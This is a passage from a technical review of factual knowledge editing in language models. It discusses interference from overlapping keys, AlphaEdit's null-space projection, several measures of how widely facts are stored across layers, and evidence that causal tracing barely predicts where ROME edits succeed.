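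The overlap may come from similar spelling, because the key is taken from the last subject token, and in the first layer the vector at that token contains little information about the rest of the name. Other examples in the appendix to *Knowledge in Superposition* fit this explanation. In GPT-2 Large, the Honda S2000 overlaps with Windows 2000 (0.41), and the Honda CBX with Final Fantasy X (0.37). Editing methods usually change later layers, where the keys reflect more of the name, so these pairs are a poor guide to which facts an ordinary edit would damage.

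### Damage from repeated edits

If each edit slightly changes other facts, the changes can add up. Write $p(k_i, k')$ for the overlap ratio between the $i$-th edited fact and an unedited one, and $\delta_i$ for the gap that edit closes. After $n$ edits, the unedited fact's value has changed by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_i, k')\,\delta_i.$$

Each later edit also partly affects the facts edited before it, so the earliest edits should be damaged most. Hu and colleagues argue that this interference grows linearly until the model fails, and they call superposition the fundamental reason editing can't continue indefinitely. When they applied ROME repeatedly to GPT-J, the model gradually lost confidence in unrelated facts and eventually forgot them.

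However, the total shift grows linearly with the number of edits only if the changes point the same way. Suppose each of 100 edits shifts a fact by 0.5 units. If they all shift it in the same direction, the total is 50 units. If each is equally likely to go either way, most of the shifts cancel and the total is typically about 5 units. The measured ratios centre on zero, so we might expect many of the shifts to cancel.

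Edits to similar facts may cancel each other out less. *Orthogonal Representation Editing* (2026) used MEMIT to edit facts of the form "The capital of [country] is [city]" and found that the edit vectors stayed closely aligned with directions these facts share. If the facts' keys also overlap positively, the changes will accumulate. The paper's method projects out the shared part, which cut the alignment to a sixth of MEMIT's while 92% of the edits still succeeded.

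### AlphaEdit: protecting the other facts

AlphaEdit tries to reduce the interference to zero. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, start with a matrix $K_0$ of keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and look for directions that none of these keys use, known as the null space. If $P$ is the matrix that projects onto those directions, then $PK_0 = 0$. Any update of the form $\Delta P$ therefore leaves the old outputs unchanged:

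$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0.$$

To find $P$, they calculate the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how heavily the existing keys use it. They discard the directions with eigenvalues above 0.01 and build $P$ from the rest. AlphaEdit then chooses $\Delta$ to minimise

$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p \rVert^2,$$

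where $K_1$ and $V_1$ contain the keys and values of the new facts, and $K_p$ contains the keys of earlier edits. The first term writes the new facts, the second keeps the update small, and the third protects the earlier edits.

The new fact may make little use of the directions that remain. In the two-dimensional example, the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées already use both dimensions, so $P$ would be zero and AlphaEdit couldn't move the Eiffel Tower at all. Suppose we add a third dimension that neither neighbour uses, and the Eiffel Tower's key has size $a$ along it. A first edit would then close

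$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+1}$$

of the gap. That is half of it if $a = 1$, but only 1% if $a = 0.1$. Protecting the other facts has turned overlap into an obstacle to the edit itself.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, found this trade-off in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they lowered the eigenvalue cutoff so that AlphaEdit protected more directions, edits damaged neighbouring facts less but succeeded much less often and carried over less well to rewordings. They suggest that the protected directions also contained information the edits needed. This is good evidence that overlap can make editing harder, although they reported averages and did not check whether the facts with the most overlap were the ones that failed.

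Only a few dozen directions exceeded the usual cutoff, so the projection $P$ was almost the identity matrix, and switching it off hardly changed the results. The penalty on the size of the update mattered far more. AlphaEdit's success is therefore weak evidence that avoiding shared directions protects other facts.

The protection is also incomplete. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that real keys use every direction at least slightly, so there is usually no true null space. In LLaMA3-8B, they found that changes to the outputs meant to be protected grew over 2,000 edits and were often larger than with MEMIT. Yet when Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to LLaMA3, AlphaEdit did less harm than MEMIT to CounterFact's neighbouring facts. The score on those facts fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and to 51.6% with MEMIT. The size of the changes to outputs for the Wikipedia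 keys therefore doesn't seem to determine how much an edit damages its closest neighbours.

With many more edits, the new facts can be lost. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the original success rates of about 99% after 2,000 CounterFact edits. After 5,000, the new answer was more probable than the old one in only 48% to 49% of cases in all four models they tested, which is no better than chance. They suggest that the method may run out of free directions. But after 10,000 edits, the rate rose to 97.8% in GPT-J and 69.4% in Llama3-8B, which would be odd if that were the cause. They couldn't rule out an evaluation error. Kwon and colleagues' AlphaEdit runs also performed much better after 5,000 edits, though on a different measure.

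### Distorting a ring of facts

The damage from an edit also depends on the new answer. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied this with 2,048 invented entities arranged in three circular orders. Each order had eight relations, which gave the entity one to four steps away in either direction. They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these facts, for example an entity, then "two steps clockwise", then the entity found there. The trained model's vectors for the entities also formed a ring when plotted.

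They then used ROME to replace a correct answer with an entity one to four steps away from it on the ring. To measure the distortion, they calculated the distances between all pairs of entity vectors before and after the edit. If $D$ and $D'$ are the two tables of distances, the distortion is

$$R = \frac{\lVert D' - D \rVert}{\lVert D \rVert}.$$

The results below are averages for the circular order that contained the edited fact.

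| Steps between old and new answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | 1.80 | 21.93 | 26.22 | 27.90 |
| Change in recall accuracy (points) | −1.5 | −67.0 | −77.1 | −77.9 |

Recall in the other two orders fell by almost as much, even though the edits didn't involve them. ROME changed the same layer every time, and the number of steps depends on the new answer. How widely the model stored the old fact therefore can't explain the trend.

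Under the interference formula, a more distant answer should require a larger change, $v_* - Wk_*$, and the overlap ratio determines how much of that change reaches each of the other facts. Nishi and colleagues didn't measure distance and overlap separately. Their model also represented all 2,048 entities with vectors of only 24 numbers, so a single edit probably did far more damage than it would in a large model.

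Nishi and colleagues found a similar pattern in two pretrained models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The vectors for the months form a ring in Llama. Using MEMIT, they inserted 36 false facts, such as that August comes eight months after January. They made the answers one, two or three months too early. The larger the error, the more distorted the ring became and the lower Llama scored on MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge and reasoning. However, this was a harsh test because each of the 12 months was the subject of three edits, which can cause problems even when the new answers are close to the old ones.

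### Editing several facts about one subject

ROME and MEMIT calculate the key at the last subject token, before the model has read any relation that comes after the subject. With such prompts, the Eiffel Tower's location and its architect have almost the same key, and their overlap ratio is close to 1. If we edit the model to place the tower in Rome and then edit its architect, nearly all of the second edit's change also applies to the location, and ROME's search for the second value does nothing to preserve "Rome".

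Duan, Duan and colleagues (*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, 2025) tested this with a dataset averaging 4.9 facts per subject, compared with 1.1 in CounterFact. They tried six editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B. ROME, MEMIT and PMET did much worse when all the edits were about one subject than when each was about a different subject. The other three methods were less effective in general, but their results differed little between the two conditions.

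In a sequence of edits, the first edit scored much lower if the last edit had the same subject. For pairs of facts about the same subject in GPT-J, the cosine similarity of the keys was close to 1. In an earlier test, making more edits per subject lowered the rewrite and paraphrase scores but not the neighborhood score. Therefore, facts interfered mostly with other facts about the same subject.

Editing the facts together doesn't solve the problem. A matrix can send a given key to only one output, so if two new facts have the same key but need different values, MEMIT's update has to be a compromise between them. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) gave every fact in a batch the same subject. The success rate dropped sharply with only two facts and fell below 50% with ten, while batch size made almost no difference when the subjects were distinct. Overlap makes these edits fail because the new facts conflict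 with each other, not with facts already stored in the model.

Even a single edit can change the subject's other facts. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example in which ROME changes the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to Britain, and the model also gives British answers about his other relationships. They tried editing at the last token of the relation instead, in the middle-to-late layers, where the model has already processed both subject and relation. That alone spread the change to other subjects with the same relation, so they added a term to keep those subjects' vectors apart. The resulting method was over 30% better than earlier ones at preserving the edited subject's other facts.

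A fact's overlap with other facts therefore depends on the token position. At the subject's last token, it overlaps most with other facts about that subject, while at the relation's last token it overlaps with facts about other subjects that have the same relation.

### Failed edits and damaged facts

Even when every edit succeeds, the damage to other facts can vary widely with overlap. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) edited facts in a model with an addressable memory by changing one row of the memory at a time. All the edits succeeded, but they leaked into other facts in the same part of the memory. Leakage was about 5% for facts whose vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with the edited fact's vector, 21% for similarities between 0.2 and 0.4, and 50% for those between 0.4 and 0.6. Randomly chosen unrelated facts barely changed.

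Overlap also predicts which facts a model forgets during ordinary training. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compared four conditions that differed in how much the new subjects' keys overlapped with the old ones. Across all four, the more the keys overlapped before training, the more the model forgot afterwards. The paper's theory also predicts less forgetting when the model is more confident of the old fact, as in the example of the two landmarks.

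Sharing directions can be useful if the other fact should change too. For example, an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should also change the tower's country. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* argues that similar keys help an edit spread to related facts when those facts need compatible changes, and cause conflict when the changes are incompatible.

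Whether overlap also makes an edit fail depends on the method. Overlap can't stop ROME from writing the new value in full, but it can weaken MEMIT's compromise between new and old facts. For a single edit to one layer, MEMIT closes

$$\frac{q}{1+q}, \qquad q = k_*^{\top}C_0^{-1}k_*,$$

of the gap, and $q$ is small when existing keys make heavy use of the same directions. In the two-dimensional example, $q$ was 1.25, which gives the five ninths mentioned earlier. If the sample text mentioned both neighbours ten times as often, $q$ would be 0.125 and MEMIT would close only one ninth. A subject with a crowded key should therefore be harder to edit with MEMIT, although the later layers in its range can make up some of the shortfall.

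Some evidence suggests that facts with many connections are harder to change. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit on 13 models, with questions ranging from broad ("What is the DNA double helix?") to specific (when it was discovered). Edits to broader knowledge spread more to related facts, but the maximum amount of that knowledge they could change was smaller. Overlap could explain both results, but Luo and colleagues defined the levels by topic and didn't compare the facts' keys. Broad questions are also more abstract and may need longer answers, and either could make the knowledge harder to edit.

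None of these studies compared a fact's overlap with the number of layers that store it, but the two explanations make different predictions. If overlap makes editing hard, the neighborhood score should fall as overlap at the edit layer rises, however many layers hold the fact. If the cause is spread, the paraphrase score should fall as the number of layers rises, even for facts whose keys overlap with almost no others.

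## How widely individual facts are stored, and how well this can be measured

To test whether widely stored facts are harder to edit, researchers need to measure spread, meaning how many layers take part in storing or recalling each fact. There is no standard measure, and the main candidates can give different numbers for the same fact. The results of all of them also depend on the details of the experiment.

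### Three ways to count layers

Suppose we have an effect for every layer, such as the tracing effect of restoring that layer's MLP output. The simplest measure of how widely a fact is stored is the number of layers whose effect is more than half the largest. The earlier comparison of Llama, Qwen3 and OLMo2 used this count.

Another measure is the effective number of layers. If $p_l$ is layer $l$'s share of the total effect, this number is

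$$\frac{1}{\sum_l p_l^2}.$$

Shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1/0.66, or about 1.5 layers, because the two smaller shares add little. Ten equal shares give 10 layers.

The last candidate measure is the length of the shortest sufficient path, which is the fewest layers that must process the subject before the model can answer correctly. It depends only on whether the answer is correct, so it doesn't show how much each layer contributes.

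The first two measures have different weaknesses, as these invented examples show.

| | Layers above half the peak | Effective number of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of 0.40, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.18 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Shares of 0.40, 0.22, 0.19 and 0.19 | 2 | 3.6 |
| One layer with an effect of 0.60, and 27 with 0.02 | 1 | 3.5 |

The first two facts are almost identical, but the count drops from 3 to 2 because one layer falls just below half the peak. In the last row, the fact depends on a single layer of a 28-layer model, and measurement error adds a tiny effect at every other layer. The error doesn't change the count, but it raises the effective number from 1 to 3.5.

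The effective number of layers also depends on how we treat layers that lower the probability of the right answer. If three layers have effects of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1, the effective number is 1.4 if we use the effects as they are, 1.8 if we drop the negative one, and 2.2 if we ignore the signs. Any study that uses this measure has to choose a rule for negative effects in advance.

### Restoring layers and removing them

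Causal tracing restores clean activations in a corrupted run. Researchers can also do the reverse, putting corrupted activations into a clean run and checking whether the model loses the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that restoring activations tests whether they are sufficient to bring the answer back, while corrupting them tests whether they are necessary to keep it.

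When several layers store a fact, restoring one layer at a time and removing one layer at a time can give opposite results.

| | Restore one layer | Remove one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Split storage (all three needed) | The answer stays lost | The model loses the answer |
| Duplicated storage (any one is enough) | The answer returns | The model keeps the answer |

The restoring experiment finds three layers for the duplicated fact and none for the split fact, while the removing experiment finds the reverse. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) adds a third case, in which the layers' contributions simply add together and both experiments find every layer. It proposes running both experiments and combining the results.

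Self-repair makes removal even less reliable. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution, so a layer that normally contributes 10 units would appear to contribute only 3. If only some facts have backups, removal will underestimate how many layers store those facts. These are the facts that should be hardest to edit if wide storage makes editing harder.

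Restoring activations has its own bias because, as we saw with Qwen3, it attributes the effects of earlier layers to later ones. In a toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to both words and makes "Prize" more likely. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back the answer, since its clean value already includes the head's contribution. Removing activations identifies both the neuron and the head. Similarly, the clean output of an MLP layer in the middle of the network depends on everything the earlier layers added to its input.

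### Why a tracing window makes facts look wide

Restoring one MLP layer usually has little effect, so researchers restore several neighbouring layers together. Hase and colleagues restored five at a time by default, so the effect they report for layer 6 comes from restoring layers 4 to 8.

If layer 6 alone stores a fact, the windows centred on layers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 all contain layer 6 and restore the answer equally well, so the fact appears to span five layers. The table extends the calculation to facts that neighbouring layers share equally, assuming that the layers' effects are additive.

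| Layers that store the fact | Layers above half the peak | Effective number of layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 11.9 |

With this window, the count above half the peak is the same for a one-layer fact and a five-layer fact, and it is lowest for the two-layer fact. The effective number ranks the facts correctly but understates the differences between them. The ten-layer fact appears only 2.4 times as wide as the one-layer fact, instead of ten times.

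Restoring several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested this on MLP layers in GPT-2 XL. The peak effect of restoring layers together was 1.40 times as high as the peak of the summed effects for 3 layers, 1.75 times for 5 and 1.59 times for 10. If neighbouring layers held duplicates of a fact, restoring all of them should achieve little more than restoring one, and these ratios should be below 1. The results therefore look more like split storage. However, Zhang and Nanda point out that restoring a whole window also stops corrupted information from flowing through it, which could raise the effect even if the layers didn't depend on each other. They recommend trying single layers first.

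### The layers a fact needs

Hochman and colleagues came closest to measuring the shortest sufficient path for individual facts, which they call an attribute-computation path. They search for it in two stages.

The first step is to find where the path ends. An operation called *lock* takes the subject's vector after a given layer and copies it into every later layer, so the subject is not processed further. The path ends at the earliest layer where the vector can be locked and the model still gives the right answer.

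Then they find which layers up to that point are necessary, using an operation called *isolate*. In the earlier example of Angela Merkel's mother tongue, this operation gives the layers outside the chosen set vectors for Bill Gates. The first chosen layer receives the unprocessed embedding of Merkel's name, and each later chosen layer receives the output of the previous chosen one.

The search begins at the embedding and skips as many layers as it can at each step. In the paper's illustration, the lock operation sets layer 9 as the end of the path. Jumping from the embedding to layer 5 fails because the model then answers "English", but jumping to layer 4 works, and the next jump reaches layer 8.

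Hochman and colleagues look for an alternative path by repeating the search without requiring it to end where the first one did. The table gives the results of both searches for the 2,000 facts they tested in each model.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length of the main path, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Mean layer where it ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
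| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Mean layer where it ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

An average fact needs about 4.9 layers in Llama and 7.0 in Qwen3, not counting the embedding. Most facts therefore need several layers, and they seem to differ in how widely they are stored. The main path ends early on average, but some main paths continue to layer 15 or 20.

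But a path's length mostly reflects how deep in the model it ends. The paper numbers layers from 0, so the average Llama path, which ends at layer 4.61, has 5.61 layers available. It skips only 0.7 of them, and the average Qwen3 path skips 2.0 of 8.97. One fact may have a longer path than another because the model uses more layers to process its subject. Some layers on the path may store nothing about the fact and only convert the subject's vector into a form that later layers can use.

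Path length is also a poor measure of duplicated storage. A fact with one five-layer path and a fact with four separate five-layer paths would both have a length of 5, though the second should be much harder to edit if the difficulty claim is right. The search for an alternative path shows that a second one exists, but not how many there are. Hochman and colleagues also joined the start of main paths to the end of alternative ones, and at least one such hybrid worked for 35.4% of the Llama prompts and 32.8% of the Qwen3 prompts. They describe their results as a lower bound on redundancy, because a step-by-step search can miss other combinations of layers and they tried only two limits on where a path could end.

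Feeding Gates's vectors to the skipped layers could distort the paths. Repeating the search with Merkel's most recent vector there instead barely changed the average length of the main path, which was 5.88 in Llama and 7.92 in Qwen3. The alternative paths kept roughly the same length but ended much deeper, at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in Llama. On average, then, the number of layers is a more stable measure than their position, but the averages don't show whether the same facts had long paths in both searches.

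Path length also varied with the kind of fact. In some cases a broad relation, such as the continent a place is on, needed fewer layers than a specific one, such as where a company has its headquarters. But the order of the relations by path length was very different in Llama and Qwen3, and also between the main and alternative paths within one model.

Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit can work at any stage the computation needs, whether or not the fact is stored there. This may apply even beyond the end of the path. When they replaced Merkel's vectors with Gates's in all the layers after that point, the model got the answer wrong for more than 99% of main paths. The model had already computed the answer by then, but its output still depended on those later vectors, so an edit there could change the output. They didn't edit any facts to check this.

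### Changing the wording or the task

A useful measure of spread should give similar results when the prompt is reworded, and the tracing peak may not. *KnowledgeDebugger* reports three different peaks for the Eiffel Tower. For the Space Needle, the peak was at layer 18 with "is located in downtown", and at layer 14 with both "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" and a third phrasing. The two landmarks' average peaks are less than one layer apart (16 and about 15.3), so in this tiny sample the peak's position depends far more on the wording than on the fact.

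These are case studies, not a statistical test, and the peaks usually stayed in the same broad region of the network. They also concern the position of the peak, which can move even if the spread stays the same. A peak that moves easily may even be a sign of wide storage, because when six layers have nearly equal effects, a slight change in the prompt can make any one of those effects the largest. Researchers would have to compare the whole curves to check this.

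Other words in the prompt can also suggest the answer. In the first two Space Needle prompts, "Seattle" was already among the ten highest-scoring tokens by layer 3, apparently because of the word "downtown". It did not appear that early in the third prompt, where "downtown" came near the start of a longer sentence. Some of what a researcher measures may therefore come from these other words rather than from the subject.

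Chen and colleagues examined rewordings on a larger scale, using neurons instead of layers. For each fact, their consistency score is

$$\frac{\text{neurons that matter for more than one wording}}{\text{neurons that matter for any wording}}.$$

If three wordings depend on neurons {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {5, 6, 7}, two of the seven neurons appear more than once, so the score is 2/7, or 0.29. In LLaMA3-8B, the facts that Chen and colleagues call inconsistent had an average score of 0.03. The consistent ones averaged only 0.16 to 0.19, so most of their neurons also changed with the wording.

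The proportion of facts classed as inconsistent depends on the threshold. With a fixed threshold, 42% of facts were classed as inconsistent by all three methods for finding neurons in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in LLaMA3-8B. With a threshold calculated from the data, the figures were 53% in GPT-2 and 70% in both LLaMA models.

Chen and colleagues conclude that, for inconsistent facts, the neurons are associated with the query rather than the fact, which they call query localization. They propose that attention selects which neurons to use. When they suppressed the attention patterns that mattered for a query, the activations of that query's neurons fell sharply, while other neurons changed little. However, the different neurons used for different wordings can all be in the same layer, so an inconsistent fact may still be narrowly stored.

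Changing the task may matter as much as changing the wording. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether a model uses the same parts of its network to recall a fact in an open question, a multiple-choice question and a true-or-false statement. For each fact and task, they trained a mask to select a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons. They wanted each set to be necessary for recalling that fact in that task, sufficient to restore the answer when placeholder tokens replaced the subject, and irrelevant to everything else.

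Elhelo and colleagues found such sets in all four models they tested. For facts about countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off a set lowered accuracy by 29% to 89% on its own task and by no more than 8% on other tasks or other facts. Restoring the set's activations recovered at least 69% of the accuracy lost when the subject was missing. They had forced the sets for different tasks not to overlap, but the sets barely overlapped even without this rule.

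This is good evidence that some of the components used to recall a fact are specific to the task. It doesn't rule out a common store, because the training penalised any component that affected other tasks, so it would have left out the components that all the tasks share. The restored activations could also contain information from such a store in earlier layers, just as the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example reflects the output of the head before it.

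Elhelo and colleagues found independent evidence against a single shared store by following OLMo-3-7B through 105 training checkpoints and recording when it learned each fact for each task. If the tasks shared one store, a model that could already recall a fact in one task should be able to use it in any other task it had learned to do. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, the model couldn't do so by the expected checkpoint. A fact may therefore have a different spread in each task, and the relevant spread for an edit is the one for the kind of prompt used to score the edit.

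Measuring at the right token may make the results more stable. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used transcoders, auxiliary networks that approximate an MLP layer with many features, few of them active at once. Each feature is meant to represent a single concept. For the first 1,000 CounterFact cases, *SCAN* estimated how much each feature contributed to the answer in Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B, then kept the most influential features.

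In both models, the selected features clustered in the shallow layers, mainly at the subject's last token, and in the middle-to-deep layers, mainly at the final token of the prompt. About half of the features were at the final token, and many of those were not specific to the fact. For example, two prompts about the native languages of different Dutch speakers both activated a feature in layer 19 that promotes "Spanish", "English" and "Arabic". Counting features like this would make a fact look much more widely stored than it is.

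Liu and colleagues then compared the features for different prompts by dividing the number they shared by the total number in either set.

| | Rewordings of the same fact | Prompts about different subjects |
|---|---|---|
| All features, Qwen3-8B | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Subject's last token only, Qwen3-8B | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| All features, Gemma2-2B | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Subject's last token only, Gemma2-2B | 0.51 | 0.15 |

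Across all features, two wordings of one fact had slightly less in common than prompts about two different subjects. Across only the features active at the subject's last token, the wordings had three to four times as much in common. This suggests that researchers should measure spread at the subject's last token, or at least report it separately from spread at the end of the prompt. However, part of the overlap may come from the subject's name, which stays the same in CounterFact's rewordings.

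### Changing the settings

The result also depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. In the same 2023 study, Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL to compare the usual method, adding random noise to the subject, with replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. With a window of five layers, the tracing effects had a clear peak around layer 16 under noise, but that peak almost vanished under replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. A flatter curve tends to have more layers above half its peak, so the same fact could look concentrated when measured with noise and spread out when measured with replacement.

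One reason is that the two methods remove different information. Noise hides everything about the Eiffel Tower, including the fact that it is a landmark. Replacing its name with "the Colosseum" preserves the information that the subject is a landmark, so tracing finds only the layers that distinguish one landmark from the other. Zhang and Nanda also suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways that ordinary text never would, and they recommend replacement where possible. But on some arithmetic problems in GPT-J, replacement rather than noise produced the sharper peak.

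The result also depends on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer, so there is nothing to restore.

How researchers score the answer also affects the result. They can measure the probability of "Paris", or the gap between the model's scores for "Paris" and "Rome" before it converts them into probabilities. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens using probability, but 1.22 times using the gap between scores. This choice affects calculations of spread such as the one by Hase and colleagues, who reduced each layer to its largest effect at any token.

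The height of the peak also varies with how confidently the model knows a fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* divided the facts each model knew into three groups by the probability of the right answer. In LLaMA-3-8B, the average fractional tracing effect peaked at 85.9% for the most confident group and 72.6% for the least confident. The most confident group also had a higher peak than the least confident in the three other models, and the peak stayed in the same region in every group. However, the middle group had the lowest peak in three of the four models, so the height didn't rise steadily with confidence.

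A low peak doesn't necessarily mean storage is wide. The same paper compared models that write from left to right with diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens. At equal levels of confidence, the peak in the diffusion model LLaDA was 18% to 57% as high as in LLaMA-3-8B. The paper concludes that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. This may be true, but the peak would also be lower if restoring one vector recovered less of the answer at every layer, even if the width stayed the same. In a diffusion model, unlike in a left-to-right model, the subject's tokens can also take in information from the words that follow them, so noise in the subject may do damage that restoring one position can't undo.

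### From average maps to individual facts

Different methods can agree well when researchers average over many facts. The diffusion study compared causal tracing with two other methods in LLaDA and another diffusion model, Dream. One estimated each MLP output's influence from gradients, and the other set the outputs to zero. Across layers, the rank correlations with tracing were 0.90 and 0.98 for gradients, and 0.95 and 0.98 for zeroing. This agreement is encouraging because zeroing removes information while tracing restores it. But all three methods used ten-layer windows, which smooth the curves and make agreement more likely.

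Averages can also hide how individual facts differ. When Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, many of the peaks lay outside layers 4 to 9, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. The average curve would be wide if each fact depended on just one layer but that layer varied between facts, and it would look much the same if every fact were spread across the network. The average maps in the diffusion study and in *SCAN* have the same limitation.

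For the difficulty claim, the important question is whether the same facts come out as widely stored each time. Researchers could measure every fact's spread with several wordings and calculate the reliability $R$, the share of the variation in measured spread that comes from real differences between facts. If editing difficulty were measured perfectly, the correlation they would observe between spread and difficulty would be

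$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R}.$$

A true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2 if the measure's reliability were 0.25, and as 0.08 if it were 0.04, which most studies would miss. None of the studies above reports the reliability of any measure of spread, so an experiment might find no link between spread and editing difficulty because its measure is unreliable, even if the link exists.

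## Whether a fact's location and spread predict the success of an edit

The closest thing to a direct test of these claims is a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues. Earlier work had compared tracing with editing only through averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared them one fact at a time, to see whether ROME works better on a fact at the layers where tracing finds it. The study tests the location claim and bears on the difficulty claim only indirectly, although one part comes close to testing it directly.

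### Tracing and editing the same facts

Hase and colleagues used ROME to edit 652 facts in GPT-J at each of nine layers. For each fact and layer, they compared the edit's rewrite score with the fractional tracing effect at that layer, using the token with the largest effect.

Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variance. If edits worked best where the model stores the fact, the correlation should be positive. It was close to zero at most other layers, and with the ROME paper's original measures it was −0.006 at layer 6. When the tracing effect was measured only at the subject's last token, where ROME makes its change, no layer showed a positive correlation.

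*KnowledgeDebugger* describes a ROME edit of Elon Musk's birthplace in GPT-2 XL, from South Africa to Germany. The edit gave similar results at layer 7, which tracing had pointed to for this fact, and at layer 17, the default.

Hase and colleagues also used regression to predict each edit's rewrite score. $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the scores that the prediction accounts for. The edit layer alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.947, and the tracing effect alone gave 0.016. Using both raised $R^2$ only to 0.948, so the tracing effect adds almost no information once we know which layer the editor changed.

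An $R^2$ of 0.947 might suggest that ROME needs a carefully chosen layer, but most of it probably comes from one bad layer. Suppose ROME averages 0.98 at eight layers and 0.02 at the ninth, and individual facts vary around their layer's average with a standard deviation of 0.07. The variance between layers is then

$$\tfrac{1}{9}\cdot\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot(0.98-0.02)^2 \approx 0.091,$$

and the variance within layers is $0.07^2$, or about 0.005. The edit layer would account for 0.091/0.096 of the total, an $R^2$ of 0.95. The real figures are very similar. ROME averaged above 0.96 at every layer but the last, and predictions from the layer alone had a typical error of 0.073. Together with the $R^2$, these figures imply an average close to zero at the last layer. So ROME worked almost anywhere except at the very end of the network.

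The tracing effect predicted edit success just as poorly in GPT-2 XL, on the zsRE dataset, and with a tracing window of ten layers instead of five. Hase and colleagues also located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero, and this predicted edit success no better.

### Five editing problems

One possible reason for the poor match is that tracing and editing have different goals. Tracing restores the old answer to a noisy prompt, while an ordinary edit writes a new answer to a clean one. Hase and colleagues therefore defined four more editing problems, some of them closer to tracing. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the five problems are:

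- **Error injection:** make the false answer "Sweden" more probable. This is the ordinary kind of edit.
- **Tracing reversal:** make the model give the answer it would give if noise hid the subject.
- **Fact erasure:** make the true answer, "Spain", less probable.
- **Fact amplification:** make "Spain" even more probable than it already is.
- **Fact forcing:** make "Spain" more probable while noise hides the subject, as in causal tracing.

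They tested four methods on each problem: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five neighbouring layers. The table gives the $R^2$ for predicting the rewrite score from the edit layer alone, and the increase in $R^2$ when the tracing effect is added.

| | ROME: layer alone | ROME: added by tracing | Fine-tuning five layers: layer alone | Fine-tuning five layers: added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
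| Error injection | 0.947 | 0.001 | 0.775 | 0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | 0.294 | 0.015 | 0.751 | 0.001 |
| Fact erasure | 0.857 | under 0.001 | 0.698 | 0.002 |
| Fact amplification | 0.880 | under 0.001 | 0.424 | 0.011 |
| Fact forcing | 0.422 | 0.003 | 0.634 | 0.032 |

The erasure results are the strongest evidence against the location claim. Tracing added at most 0.003 with any of the four methods, even though knowing where the model stores a fact should help to remove it.

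The largest gain, 3.2 percentage points, came from fact forcing with fine-tuning. It is small but not negligible, because tracing explained about an eleventh of the 36.6% of variance that the edit layer left unexplained. Hase and colleagues attribute the gain to the noisy prompt, since fact amplification, which has the same goal but uses a clean prompt, gained less. Tracing thus predicted edit success best when the edit copied the conditions of the tracing experiment. That has little practical value, because nobody needs a model to recall facts about subjects hidden by noise.

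### The 74 facts with concentrated effects

Tracing effects usually cover many layers, so an edit to almost any layer may reach one that stores part of the fact. This could hide a real connection between location and success. To check, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 of 652 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers. For each of these facts, no more than three layers, besides the one with the largest effect, had at least half that effect.

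The results barely changed. For ordinary ROME edits to these facts, the edit layer gave an $R^2$ of 0.927, the tracing effect gave 0.02, and both together gave 0.929. Across all the editing problems and methods, tracing again added at most 3.2 points.

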